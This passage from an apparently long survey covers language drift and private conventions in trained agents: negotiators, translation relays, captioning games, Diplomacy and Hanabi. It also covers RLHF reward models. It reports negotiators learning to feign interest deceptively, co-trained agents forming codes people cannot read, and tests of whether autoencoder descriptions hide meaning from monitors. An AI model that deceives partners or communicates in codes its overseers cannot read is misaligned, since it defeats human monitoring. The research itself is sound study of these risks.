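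Cao and colleagues trained a probe to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For prosocial pairs, it predicted 81% of the values of the agent that moved second, against a baseline of 20%, but only 26% of the values of the agent that moved first. One agent reported its values, while the other listened and chose the division. A code that people can't read can therefore still be decoded, although the researchers could train the probe only because they knew the true values.

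A decoder for one pair of agents might not work for another. In another experiment, one agent learned to communicate with five prosocial partners. The researchers ranked each partner's symbol pairs by how often it used them, then correlated the rankings between partners. The correlations ranged from about −0.23 to 0.27, so each partner had largely its own code even though all five communicated with the same agent.

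The Facebook agents were selfish too, but their messages carried information, probably because imitation had given the words meanings before the agents were trained with rewards. Imitation also made deception possible, since an agent can feign interest in a book only if its partner takes "book" to mean a book.

### Language-model negotiators in 2026

Language models start with far more English than the 2017 agents did, and recent negotiators have mostly kept it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a fixed seller. For a deal that both sides can afford, the reward is

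(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

If the buyer has $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they settle on $35, the buyer earns 15/20, or 0.75. The training contained no human negotiations to imitate.

At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. It soon learned to make very low offers, which led to deadlock between about the 12th and 20th rounds of training, and then learned to support its offers with persuasion in ordinary language. Each turn also includes private reasoning that the seller never sees. Liu and colleagues tracked prices, deals and budgets through training, but not readability, so the evidence that the dialogues were readable is their description of them.

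In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) looked more closely at the wording. They trained seller models of four sizes against fixed buyers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Each turn contained two or three sentences for the buyer and a coded list of terms for the computer. A sample negotiation over a car is easy to follow. The seller thanks the buyer for keeping the premium interior and accepts $40,000 if the deal includes a service plan and accessories.

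The smallest model's wording got worse when the researchers raised its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, to ten times the standard value. Fragments of the coded list leaked into the prose in 91.6% of its turns, and 53.4% of turns began with "I appreciate", compared with 17.5% at three times the standard rate. The model still scored higher on average than its untrained version, so the reward alone did not reveal the problem. Most of the gain came against a buyer from the same family of models as the training partners.

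A seller that otherwise passed the researchers' checks showed milder repetition. This seller, the largest model at three times the standard rate, began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, though it still wrote in English. The buyers in this experiment also saw a running list of the terms proposed so far, so they could follow an offer even if the prose became less informative. That weakens one of the pressures that might keep the prose clear.

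Both studies kept the partner fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had done, so their readable messages are little evidence of whether language models that adapt to each other would stay readable. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it trains language-model agents by having them negotiate with one another. The average number of rounds needed to reach agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9 during training. Clearer proposals, a private shorthand or a greater readiness to give in could each have caused that drop.

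Headlines about secret machine languages returned in early 2026 with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some posts called for private, encrypted channels. Kahn points out that the models behind those agents were no longer learning, so their activity on the site could not reinforce a new code. They were more likely imitating human writing, including science fiction and, as Batra noted, press coverage of his own 2017 experiment. Two of three widely shared screenshots were linked to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn sees a more realistic risk in future agents that keep learning by reinforcement while they work together, because they would not have to keep to the language people taught them.

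## Translation and captioning games: how language drift was measured and reduced

The negotiating agents' repeated words were hard to interpret because nobody knew what each message was supposed to convey. Translation and captioning games remove this uncertainty because the agent has to translate a given French sentence or describe a given picture. Researchers can then compare its message with English that people wrote for the same sentence or picture. The agents can already write English when the game begins, so any decline in their English must come from the training that follows.

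### A relay from French to German

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, divided a translation between two agents. One turned French into English, and the other turned that English into German. Both had learned from human translations of TED talks. They then practised together on the captions of 30,000 pictures, which the researchers had in all three languages. During practice, the agent that wrote English earned the reward

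log p(German caption | English message)

The sender's reward was the log of the probability that its partner gave to the correct German caption after reading the sender's English message. The partner was learning from the German captions at the same time, so it could adapt to whatever English it received. The researchers kept the human English captions for testing.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100, based on how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. The German score measures success at the task, and the English score measures how much of the starting language survives. BLEU penalises correct paraphrases, so a large fall is more informative than the exact level.

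Training on this reward alone raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. Its partner still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at a table.

One pair of agents started using "punk" to mean "child". The human caption contained "child" in 35 test examples, and the agent wrote "punk" in 15 of them. No training text linked the two words, so the pair must have invented this meaning during practice.

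### Three types of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues classify language drift by what has gone wrong. Their agents played a captioning game with cartoon scenes. The speaker saw two scenes and described one, and the listener had to pick it out. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if it chose wrongly. Each scene came with about six captions written by people.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. For example, one speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured this kind of drift by the probability that a language model trained on human text gave to each message.

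In semantic drift, words stop matching the things they describe. A speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. Using "punk" for a child is the same kind of error. The researchers measured this drift with a model that predicts captions from pictures, and counted the words each message shared with the human captions.

In pragmatic drift, the speaker relies on its partner to understand something that a person would not, even though the message can be grammatical and true. In one test, the speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the speaker's partner chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. The 2017 negotiators' habit of saying "I agree" before a counter-offer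 was a similar problem.

Pragmatic drift is the hardest type to detect because the text contains no error. The researchers estimated it by comparing the success of the speaker's own partner and human listeners.

### How well people understood the speakers

They collected 400 human choices for each speaker, using pairs of similar scenes. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Speaker | Success with its own partner | Success with people |
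|---|---|---|
| Reward training only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model after reward training | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward training mixed with captioning practice | 94% | 71% |
| Reranking (product of experts) | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking (noisy channel) | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that began without human language communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people did no better than guessing when they interpreted its messages. The captioning models changed by reward training also did better with their partners, but people understood them less well than the original captioning model.

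The KL penalty removed most of the structural drift. The average log probability of a message fell from −8.6 to −442 without the penalty, but only to −11.8 with it. Although the penalty kept the text fluent, people still understood the penalised speaker 9 percentage points less often than the original model.

The speaker could have done much better, since human listeners were right 97% of the time when a person chose the caption that best distinguished the two scenes.

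### Rewarding fluency, then meaning

Lee and colleagues first tried to stop the drift by adding a fluency score to the reward:

log p(German caption | message) + β · log p_LM(message)

Here p_LM is the probability that a language model trained on human English gives to the message, and β sets how much fluency counts. They then added a picture score from a separate model trained to match captions with photographs, a remedy they call visual grounding. The score rewards a message for fitting the picture that the French caption describes.

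The table shows results with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Training | English score (language) | German score (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German-writing agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and picture score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and fluency score | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward and both scores | 23.7 | 27.9 |

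Much of the improvement came from the fluency score, which mainly restored grammar. Lee and colleagues checked how often the agent used a word that appeared in the human translation. With the fluency score, the rate rose from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for words such as "the". For nouns it rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. In one caption, a football player dressed in white and red became "a player of white and red", which sounds like English but no longer mentions football or clothing.

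This happens because the language model never sees the French sentence, so a fluent message about any subject can earn a high score. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the message "democracy is a political system" means two elephants and a lion.

Adding the picture score raised the rate to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. The researchers found no cases like "punk" in the agents trained with both scores. These agents' messages were better translations than the messages from agents trained for fluency alone, but slightly less probable under the language model, so a monitor that checked only fluency would have scored the worse messages higher.

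Neither score addresses pragmatic drift, since a true and fluent caption can still carry a private meaning. The picture score is also useful only for things a picture can show. Part of the improvement may come from learning to write captions after starting with TED talks. With a language model trained on captions, the English score reached 25.1 without the picture score and 26.2 with it.

Both remedies improved the language and the task score together. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that limiting drift limits reward, because the proof concerns the best possible model and the translation agents were not close to it. A network trained directly from French to German scored higher, at 30.7. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested their theorem in an experiment. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by narrowing the range of codes the agents have to search.

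### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues changed the training procedure instead of the reward. Each cycle starts by copying the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher practises the task with its partner for several thousand steps, during which its language may drift. It then writes messages for a set of inputs, and the student is trained to imitate them for only a few hundred steps. Finally, the partner adapts to the updated student.

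The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the previous one. A learner who sees only a few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. The student already writes English, so brief imitation should pass on the teacher's better translations without most of the quirks the teacher has developed. After most cycles, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

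Lu and colleagues tested the method on the French–English–German relay. They used a different training algorithm from Lee and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. The last column shows how often another model could pick the right picture out of 20 based on the message. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| Training | German score | English score | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
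| Before practice | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task reward and human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning preserved the English score and produced the best German. It made the English more fluent than before practice but no better at identifying the picture, so on average it prevented semantic drift without improving the meaning. The agents still had trouble with rare words. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, one wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue".

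Replaying human translations during practice worked nearly as well by these measures. Lu and colleagues stress that this method has a trade-off, because giving the human data five times as much weight lowered the German score to 24.6.

Twenty-two people also compared translations. When they could see the French sentence, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from training on the task reward alone 88% of the time. They preferred them to the agent's translations from before practice 60% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. These judgements concern the quality of the text and cannot show whether the agents had a private understanding.

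The protection lasts only while the cycles continue. When the researchers stopped them and went back to ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

A KL penalty did worse than no remedy at all in this experiment. Writing the divergence from a reference model as

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref]

separates it into two parts. H(π) is the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's messages, and E[log π_ref] is their average log probability under the reference model. Penalising the divergence therefore rewards randomness as well as fluency, and Lu and colleagues blame the randomness. Their reference model had learned only to write captions and knew nothing about the French sentence. The usual penalty compares an agent with its own starting policy, so this result does not count strongly against it.

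Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained agents for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020). The English of agents trained with replayed human data suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight could delay the collapse but hurt the task score. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave real human translations a lower probability, so their fluent output had become a narrower kind of English.

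The supervised variant combines seeded iterated learning with replay. The teacher practises the task and learns from human translations at the same time, while the student imitates only the teacher. This avoided the collapse seen under replay and gave the highest English score, with a similar German score. Its agents predicted human translations better than those trained with plain seeded iterated learning, but worse than those trained with replay. The collapse under replay began when the task and the human data started pulling the network's weights in opposite directions. This is a correlation, and the researchers do not know exactly how such a conflict would cause drift.

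### Choosing among sentences from a fixed model

Reranking prevents the reward from changing how the agent writes. Lazaridou and colleagues froze their captioning model, drew 20 captions from it for each target scene, and used the reward only to learn which caption to send. Their most successful version, the noisy channel, scores a caption s by

p(target | s) · p(s | target scene)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the right scene. The second is the caption's probability under the frozen model. Suppose "Mike has a hat" has a probability of 0.5 but fits both scenes equally well. Its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A caption with a probability of 0.3 that identifies the target 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29, so the speaker sends it instead.

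This speaker raised the success rate from 78% to 86% with human listeners and from 77% to 83% with its own partner. Its language stayed close to that of the captioning model, with an average log probability of −10.0 compared with −8.6. The other version, the product of experts, learns a general preference score and does not separately estimate the listener's choice. It described the tent as "in the tree", probably because some of the 20 captions were wrong and the reward favoured one of the wrong ones.

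Pragmatic drift can occur even when the speaker can choose only correct sentences. In another experiment, the product-of-experts speaker chose only among captions that people had written for the target. Human listeners succeeded 92% of the time and the speaker's partner agent 88%. When the researchers also let the reward change both agents' vision networks, the partner's success rose to 96% and the human listeners' fell to 88%. The agents had adapted to each other in how they chose and interpreted human sentences.

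One way to limit this adaptation is to train the speaker with a fixed listener that has already learned from human captions. With such a listener, human success rose from 81% to 86% for the product of experts and from 86% to 87% for the noisy channel. But reranking works only if the frozen model produces at least one useful message among its samples, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect a general language model that is only loosely tied to the picture to do poorly.

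### Several tasks with one shared listener

A listener that must understand several speakers has less freedom to develop a private code with any one of them. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) begins by studying this idea in a game small enough to solve exactly.

An instructor sees a triangle or a square and tells an executor which button to press. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct colour, and q the probability that the executor presses the colour it hears. The pair succeeds if both do this or if neither does, so the chance of success is

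pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Reward training changes p in proportion to q − ½, and q in proportion to p − ½. If q = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the executor usually follows the words, but the instructor usually names the wrong colour. At first q falls twice as fast as p rises. Once q drops below ½, p falls too, and eventually both reach zero. The instructor then always says "blue" for red, the executor always presses red when it hears "blue", and the pair wins every time. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings reverse whenever p + q starts below 1.

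A second task swaps the correct colours and has its own instructor but the same executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, their initial effects on the executor cancel out, because what is wrong in one task is right in the other. The instructors then learn to use the words as the executor already understands them, and the words keep their meanings as long as q starts above ½. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each.

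The researchers then tried the method in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chooses from 500 written instructions and an executor controls an army. Both agents first learned by imitating 5,392 games played by pairs of people. For multitask training, they created different versions of the game by changing the strengths of the military units. Each version had its own instructor, and all the instructors shared one executor.

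After learning to imitate people, the agents won 30.3% of games against simple computer opponents. Ordinary reward training raised this to 65.7%, and multitask training raised it to 76.5%. To test whether the instructions had kept their meaning, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The executor from ordinary reward training then won 48.4% of games, and the one from multitask training won 60.7%.

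Much of that advantage came from extra practice. The multitask executor had trained on three versions of the game, with as many games in each as the ordinary executor played in total. When the ordinary executor received three times as much training, it won 59.2% of games with the imitation instructor, almost as many as the multitask executor. In three other tests with unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor still led by about 2 to 4 percentage points. With its own instructor, the ordinary executor did better after the same total practice, winning 86.9% of games.

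Jacob and colleagues also checked which units the executors built when told to build a particular type. They added up the proportion of wrong units for each type, and the total was 2.98 for ordinary training and 1.98 for multitask training, so multitask training reduced semantic drift but left much of it. The meaning of "swordman" changed more than that of most words, because spearmen were slightly stronger and an executor that built them by mistake tended to win. The reward therefore favoured a particular change of meaning, whereas in the small signalling games different codes earned the same reward.

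The fixed list of instructions ruled out structural drift. The experiment included no tests with human partners, so it did not directly measure pragmatic drift.

### Human data and larger models

Replay and the supervised variant of seeded iterated learning need human examples throughout reward training. Plain seeded iterated learning, reranking and multitask training need them only to create the starting model. Reranking is safer, though, if the listener has also learned from people. The fluency and picture scores come from models already trained on human data, but the picture score also requires a suitable picture for every training sentence.

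No published work appears to have tested seeded iterated learning on a large model, and Jacob and colleagues used small networks. The KL penalty, however, is now part of a method for describing the activations of large language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. As in the translation relay, the reward depends on what the second model recovers, not on whether people can understand the message. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the descriptions stay fluent because the first model learns a writing style before reward training, and a KL penalty then discourages it from departing from that style.

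In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one such pair, built from a model with 7 billion parameters, used a private code. Another model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. If the pair had relied on unusual uses of words, the reconstructions should have become much worse. Reconstruction quality fell by only 2.1% of the difference between using the original description and using one for unrelated activations.

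The descriptions were much less reliable about details. Denamganaï changed one claim in a description to make it false, then compared the reconstructions from the two versions. The original gave the better reconstruction 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also assumes that the original descriptions were true. The result resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that fluent text can lose its meaning.

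Private codes appeared in a synthetic test with known correct answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs trained together consistently came to depend on false wording, and that two natural changes to the training did not prevent this.

Captioning games with larger models have given more encouraging results, but mostly on measures that would not detect pragmatic drift. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen-VL to write captions that help a listener find one picture among 1,250. The captions' similarity to human ones rose from 27.8 to 29.0 on a strict version of BLEU.

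*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) comes closer to rewarding human understanding. Its speaker learned from a model of where human listeners look while they interpret a description. That speaker produced more useful and concise descriptions than one rewarded only for the listener's final choice.

Another recent approach tests agents on the same events to see whether they share a word's meaning, and restricts them to words that pass. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), this reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But two agents that both used "punk" to mean a child could pass the test, because it only checks whether agents agree with each other.

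## Diplomacy and Hanabi: self-play agents with human partners

Players who cannot talk can still signal through their moves, and an agent that has only played with copies of itself may use signals that nobody else recognises. Diplomacy and Hanabi are standard tests of this problem.

### Why self-play is enough in chess but not in Diplomacy

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives a player the same result on average, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that average against any opponent. A program that finds such a strategy therefore doesn't need to know how people play. Self-play can find one in principle, although KataGo's trouble with rings shows that real programs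 only approximate it.

This guarantee no longer applies when players need allies. In Diplomacy, seven players use armies and fleets to compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they can propose an alliance only through their orders.

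Suppose two players each have a unit next to the same enemy province. Their attack succeeds if one unit moves in and the other supports that move, and it fails if both move or both support. Either division of roles works equally well, and neither player gains by switching alone. Copies of one agent can settle on either arrangement and succeed every time, but their attacks with a new partner who expects the other arrangement will always fail.

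### Diplomacy without human games

Earlier Diplomacy programs started from human play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned to imitate players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot used networks trained on human games to look one turn ahead. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained without any human games.

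A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn. DORA's network proposes a short list of combinations for each player, and an algorithm calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. The network then learns from that result. To find good combinations that the network missed, the program makes small changes to the best ones on the list and keeps any that improve the expected score.

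The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, it won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. But programs trained specifically to beat DORA won up to 90% of their games against it.

In the seven-player game, a player who holds C supply centres at a draw scores

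C² / (sum of every player's C²)

The researchers seated one copy of one program with six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%. The table includes a human-initialised agent, which started from networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. During self-play, it still drew its candidate moves from the original human-trained network.

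| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on the run |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when a single copy played among six copies of the other, and the lone SearchBot did far worse than the lone DORA. A difference in strength could explain DORA's score, but it cannot explain both results.

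The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly when placed among copies of the other. Each run had therefore settled on its own conventions, as in the lever game, rather than on a general "machine" way of playing. The starting point seems to influence which conventions an agent reaches, since the human-initialised agent did very well among programs based on human play and very badly among DORAs.

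### Planning with a model of human players

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that even an agent initialised from human play became worse at predicting human moves as ordinary self-play training continued. They therefore added a KL penalty to the planning the agent does before every turn.

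The program considers up to 30 likely actions for each player. It assumes that each player tries to score highly, subject to a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a policy trained to imitate people. Each player's best choice depends on the others', so the algorithm runs many rounds. In each one, every simulated player chooses an action, and the algorithm updates its estimate of how well each option does against the other players' choices. The probabilities of choosing each option approach those given by the exponential formula for a KL penalty, with the option's average score so far as its reward.

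Suppose people choose a standard action 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, and the unusual action would raise the score by 5 percentage points. The formula gives the unusual action a probability of 1.6% at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 0.01, and almost 100% at λ = 0.0001.

No single value of λ fits all human players, since some follow common habits and others calculate more. The program therefore draws λ at random for each simulated player in each round, from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. This means it models the other players as more or less human-like but is almost free to choose the best reply. On the first turn it uses higher values, so that its openings resemble human ones.

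The researchers used this kind of planning during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different ranges of λ.

### Two hundred games with people

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games in the 2022 tournament. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play as well as possible against the imitation policy. Each program played 50 games.

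| Program | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games and are based on a rating that adjusts for the opponents' strength and the country played. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. But in separate matches among programs, the two Diplodocus versions averaged 28–29% and BRBot 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than real people do.

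DORA scored close to an equal share, so it could still compete among people despite its private conventions. But it did much worse than in the two-player version, where it had beaten top players without any information about human habits.

A KL penalty can discourage better choices, but in Diplomacy it helped the agent win, because a move that depends on an ally is only good if the ally cooperates. The main drawback was that the penalty required a large collection of human games.

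### Other-play: hiding the names of the colours

Researchers working on Hanabi have tried to get the same compatibility without human games. In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in a partner's hand. The game ends when the players make their third wrong play.

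In Hanabi, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-play, the method they proposed, makes such conventions useless during training. It looks for the policy that maximises

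average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the team's score and φ is a random relabelling of the colours. The two agents see the same game with the colours renamed differently. If one agent tries to use "blue" as a code for discarding, its partner may see the hint as red in one game and green in the next, so the code never becomes reliable. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so the literal content of a hint survives the relabelling.

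Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Among agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, it raised that score from 17.65 to 22.07. Other-play barely changed self-play scores, which stayed at about 24.

Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. A game ends early if the players make three mistakes, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. An earlier agent, hand-coded to play well with people, had averaged about 15 points.

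Relabelling removes only the conventions that depend on which colour is which. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works whatever the colours are called. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play has a related weakness, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the best score and the method doesn't reliably choose the same one. An agreed rule for breaking ties solves the problem, but other-play was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements.

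### Off-belief learning: ignoring why a partner acted

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes conventions by changing how an agent interprets past moves. The agent assumes that a random player made all previous moves and that a competent partner will make all future ones. It therefore treats a hint that a card is green as information about the card's color, not as advice about whether to play it. The agent still has a reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the information well.

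They illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without penalty, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code. With a partner from another run, they score 10 if the two codes agree and −10 if they are opposite. Agents trained by off-belief learning give up the 5 points to let Bob see the pet, and score 5 with any partner trained the same way.

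The method can then reintroduce conventions in steps. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution once the level below is fixed, so separate training runs should agree. The table gives their average Hanabi scores. In the last column, the partner is a network trained to imitate people, not a person.

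| Method | With itself | With another training run | With the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Giving up conventions altogether lowers the score by about three points. Higher levels recover those points, but they rely on unstated meanings. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) used the same measure of conventions as Fukushima and Puphal. Judging by the literal hints alone, 7.8% of plays at level 1 should have failed, and 6.3% did. At level 5, 24.1% should have failed, but only 2.4% did. Hu and colleagues argue that a person can understand these conventions by reasoning up from the level below, but they did not test this with people.

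Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. In the lever game, both players act at once, so there are no past moves to reinterpret and the method is no different from self-play. Diplomacy players also submit their orders simultaneously. Researchers can treat these orders as a sequence, but the sequence they choose may change the solution.

### Hanabi since 2025

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players by training networks to imitate about 100,000 two-player games from an online community, then improving them through self-play with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the resulting agents were weak or incompatible with human play. The researchers released only 1,858 of these games, to test how well other methods could do with little human data.

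| Training | Human games used | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitation policy | About 100,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |

A well-designed method that used no human games therefore scored higher than the methods that used a small number of them, but lower than one that used the full collection. These scores may not apply to players outside that online community, and the researchers have not yet tested the stand-ins in games with people.

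They also tried the language model DeepSeek-R1 without any Hanabi training. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the community's conventions. Learning from human text evidently did not make it a good partner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found a similar gap in strategy. Holds made up 58.9% of the orders given by the language model Mistral-Small, often wasting the turn. More forceful instructions reduced this to 40.8%.

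### Compatible with people or understood by them

Almost all of these experiments measure scores. *ConventionPlay* (2026), for example, defines two agents as compatible if they earn a high joint return. But a person can earn a high joint score with an agent without being able to predict or explain its moves.

The Diplomacy study came closer to testing understanding when three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. Two thought it cooperated well, while the third rated its cooperation "poor" and its play "very weak". Each expert saw different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. They agreed more about DORA, which one expert thought tended to "misjudge what humans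 are likely to do".

Fukushima and colleagues examined how people responded to hints in 2,040 older Hanabi games with three handwritten agents. Two of the agents chose each hint according to the action they were meant to prompt. When people played a card right after such a hint, the play failed about 8% of the time, compared with 31% after a hint from the third agent, which did not choose hints this way. The difference may not reflect understanding, because the first two agents also pointed to playable cards more often, so someone who simply played whatever card the agent pointed to would also have done better with them.

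People's preferences for partners don't always match their scores with them. According to Fukushima and colleagues, a 2021 Hanabi study found that people preferred rule-based partners to reinforcement-learning ones even though they scored similarly with both. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), 20 people scored higher with the new agent on four of five layouts and also preferred it as a partner.

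An agent can also be easy to understand and still be a bad partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. GPT held a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. Gemini had previously identified the yellow card as a 1. It now hinted "1" again, which pointed to both cards, and expected GPT to play the newly identified red one. GPT assumed, as many human players do, that a hint points only to useful cards, so it chose the yellow one. Both models explained their choices in plain English, so a reader can see where their assumptions differed.

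## Language models optimised against a learned reward

The rules of Hanabi or chess determine the score exactly, but no rule can score a summary or a piece of advice. For such tasks, developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model can raise its score by writing answers that people would prefer or answers that the reward model overrates.

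### How a reward model learns

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe this as the standard choice. Training then minimises the average, over all the comparisons, of

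loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the answer the annotator preferred scores 2 points more than the other, the reward model gives that preference a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

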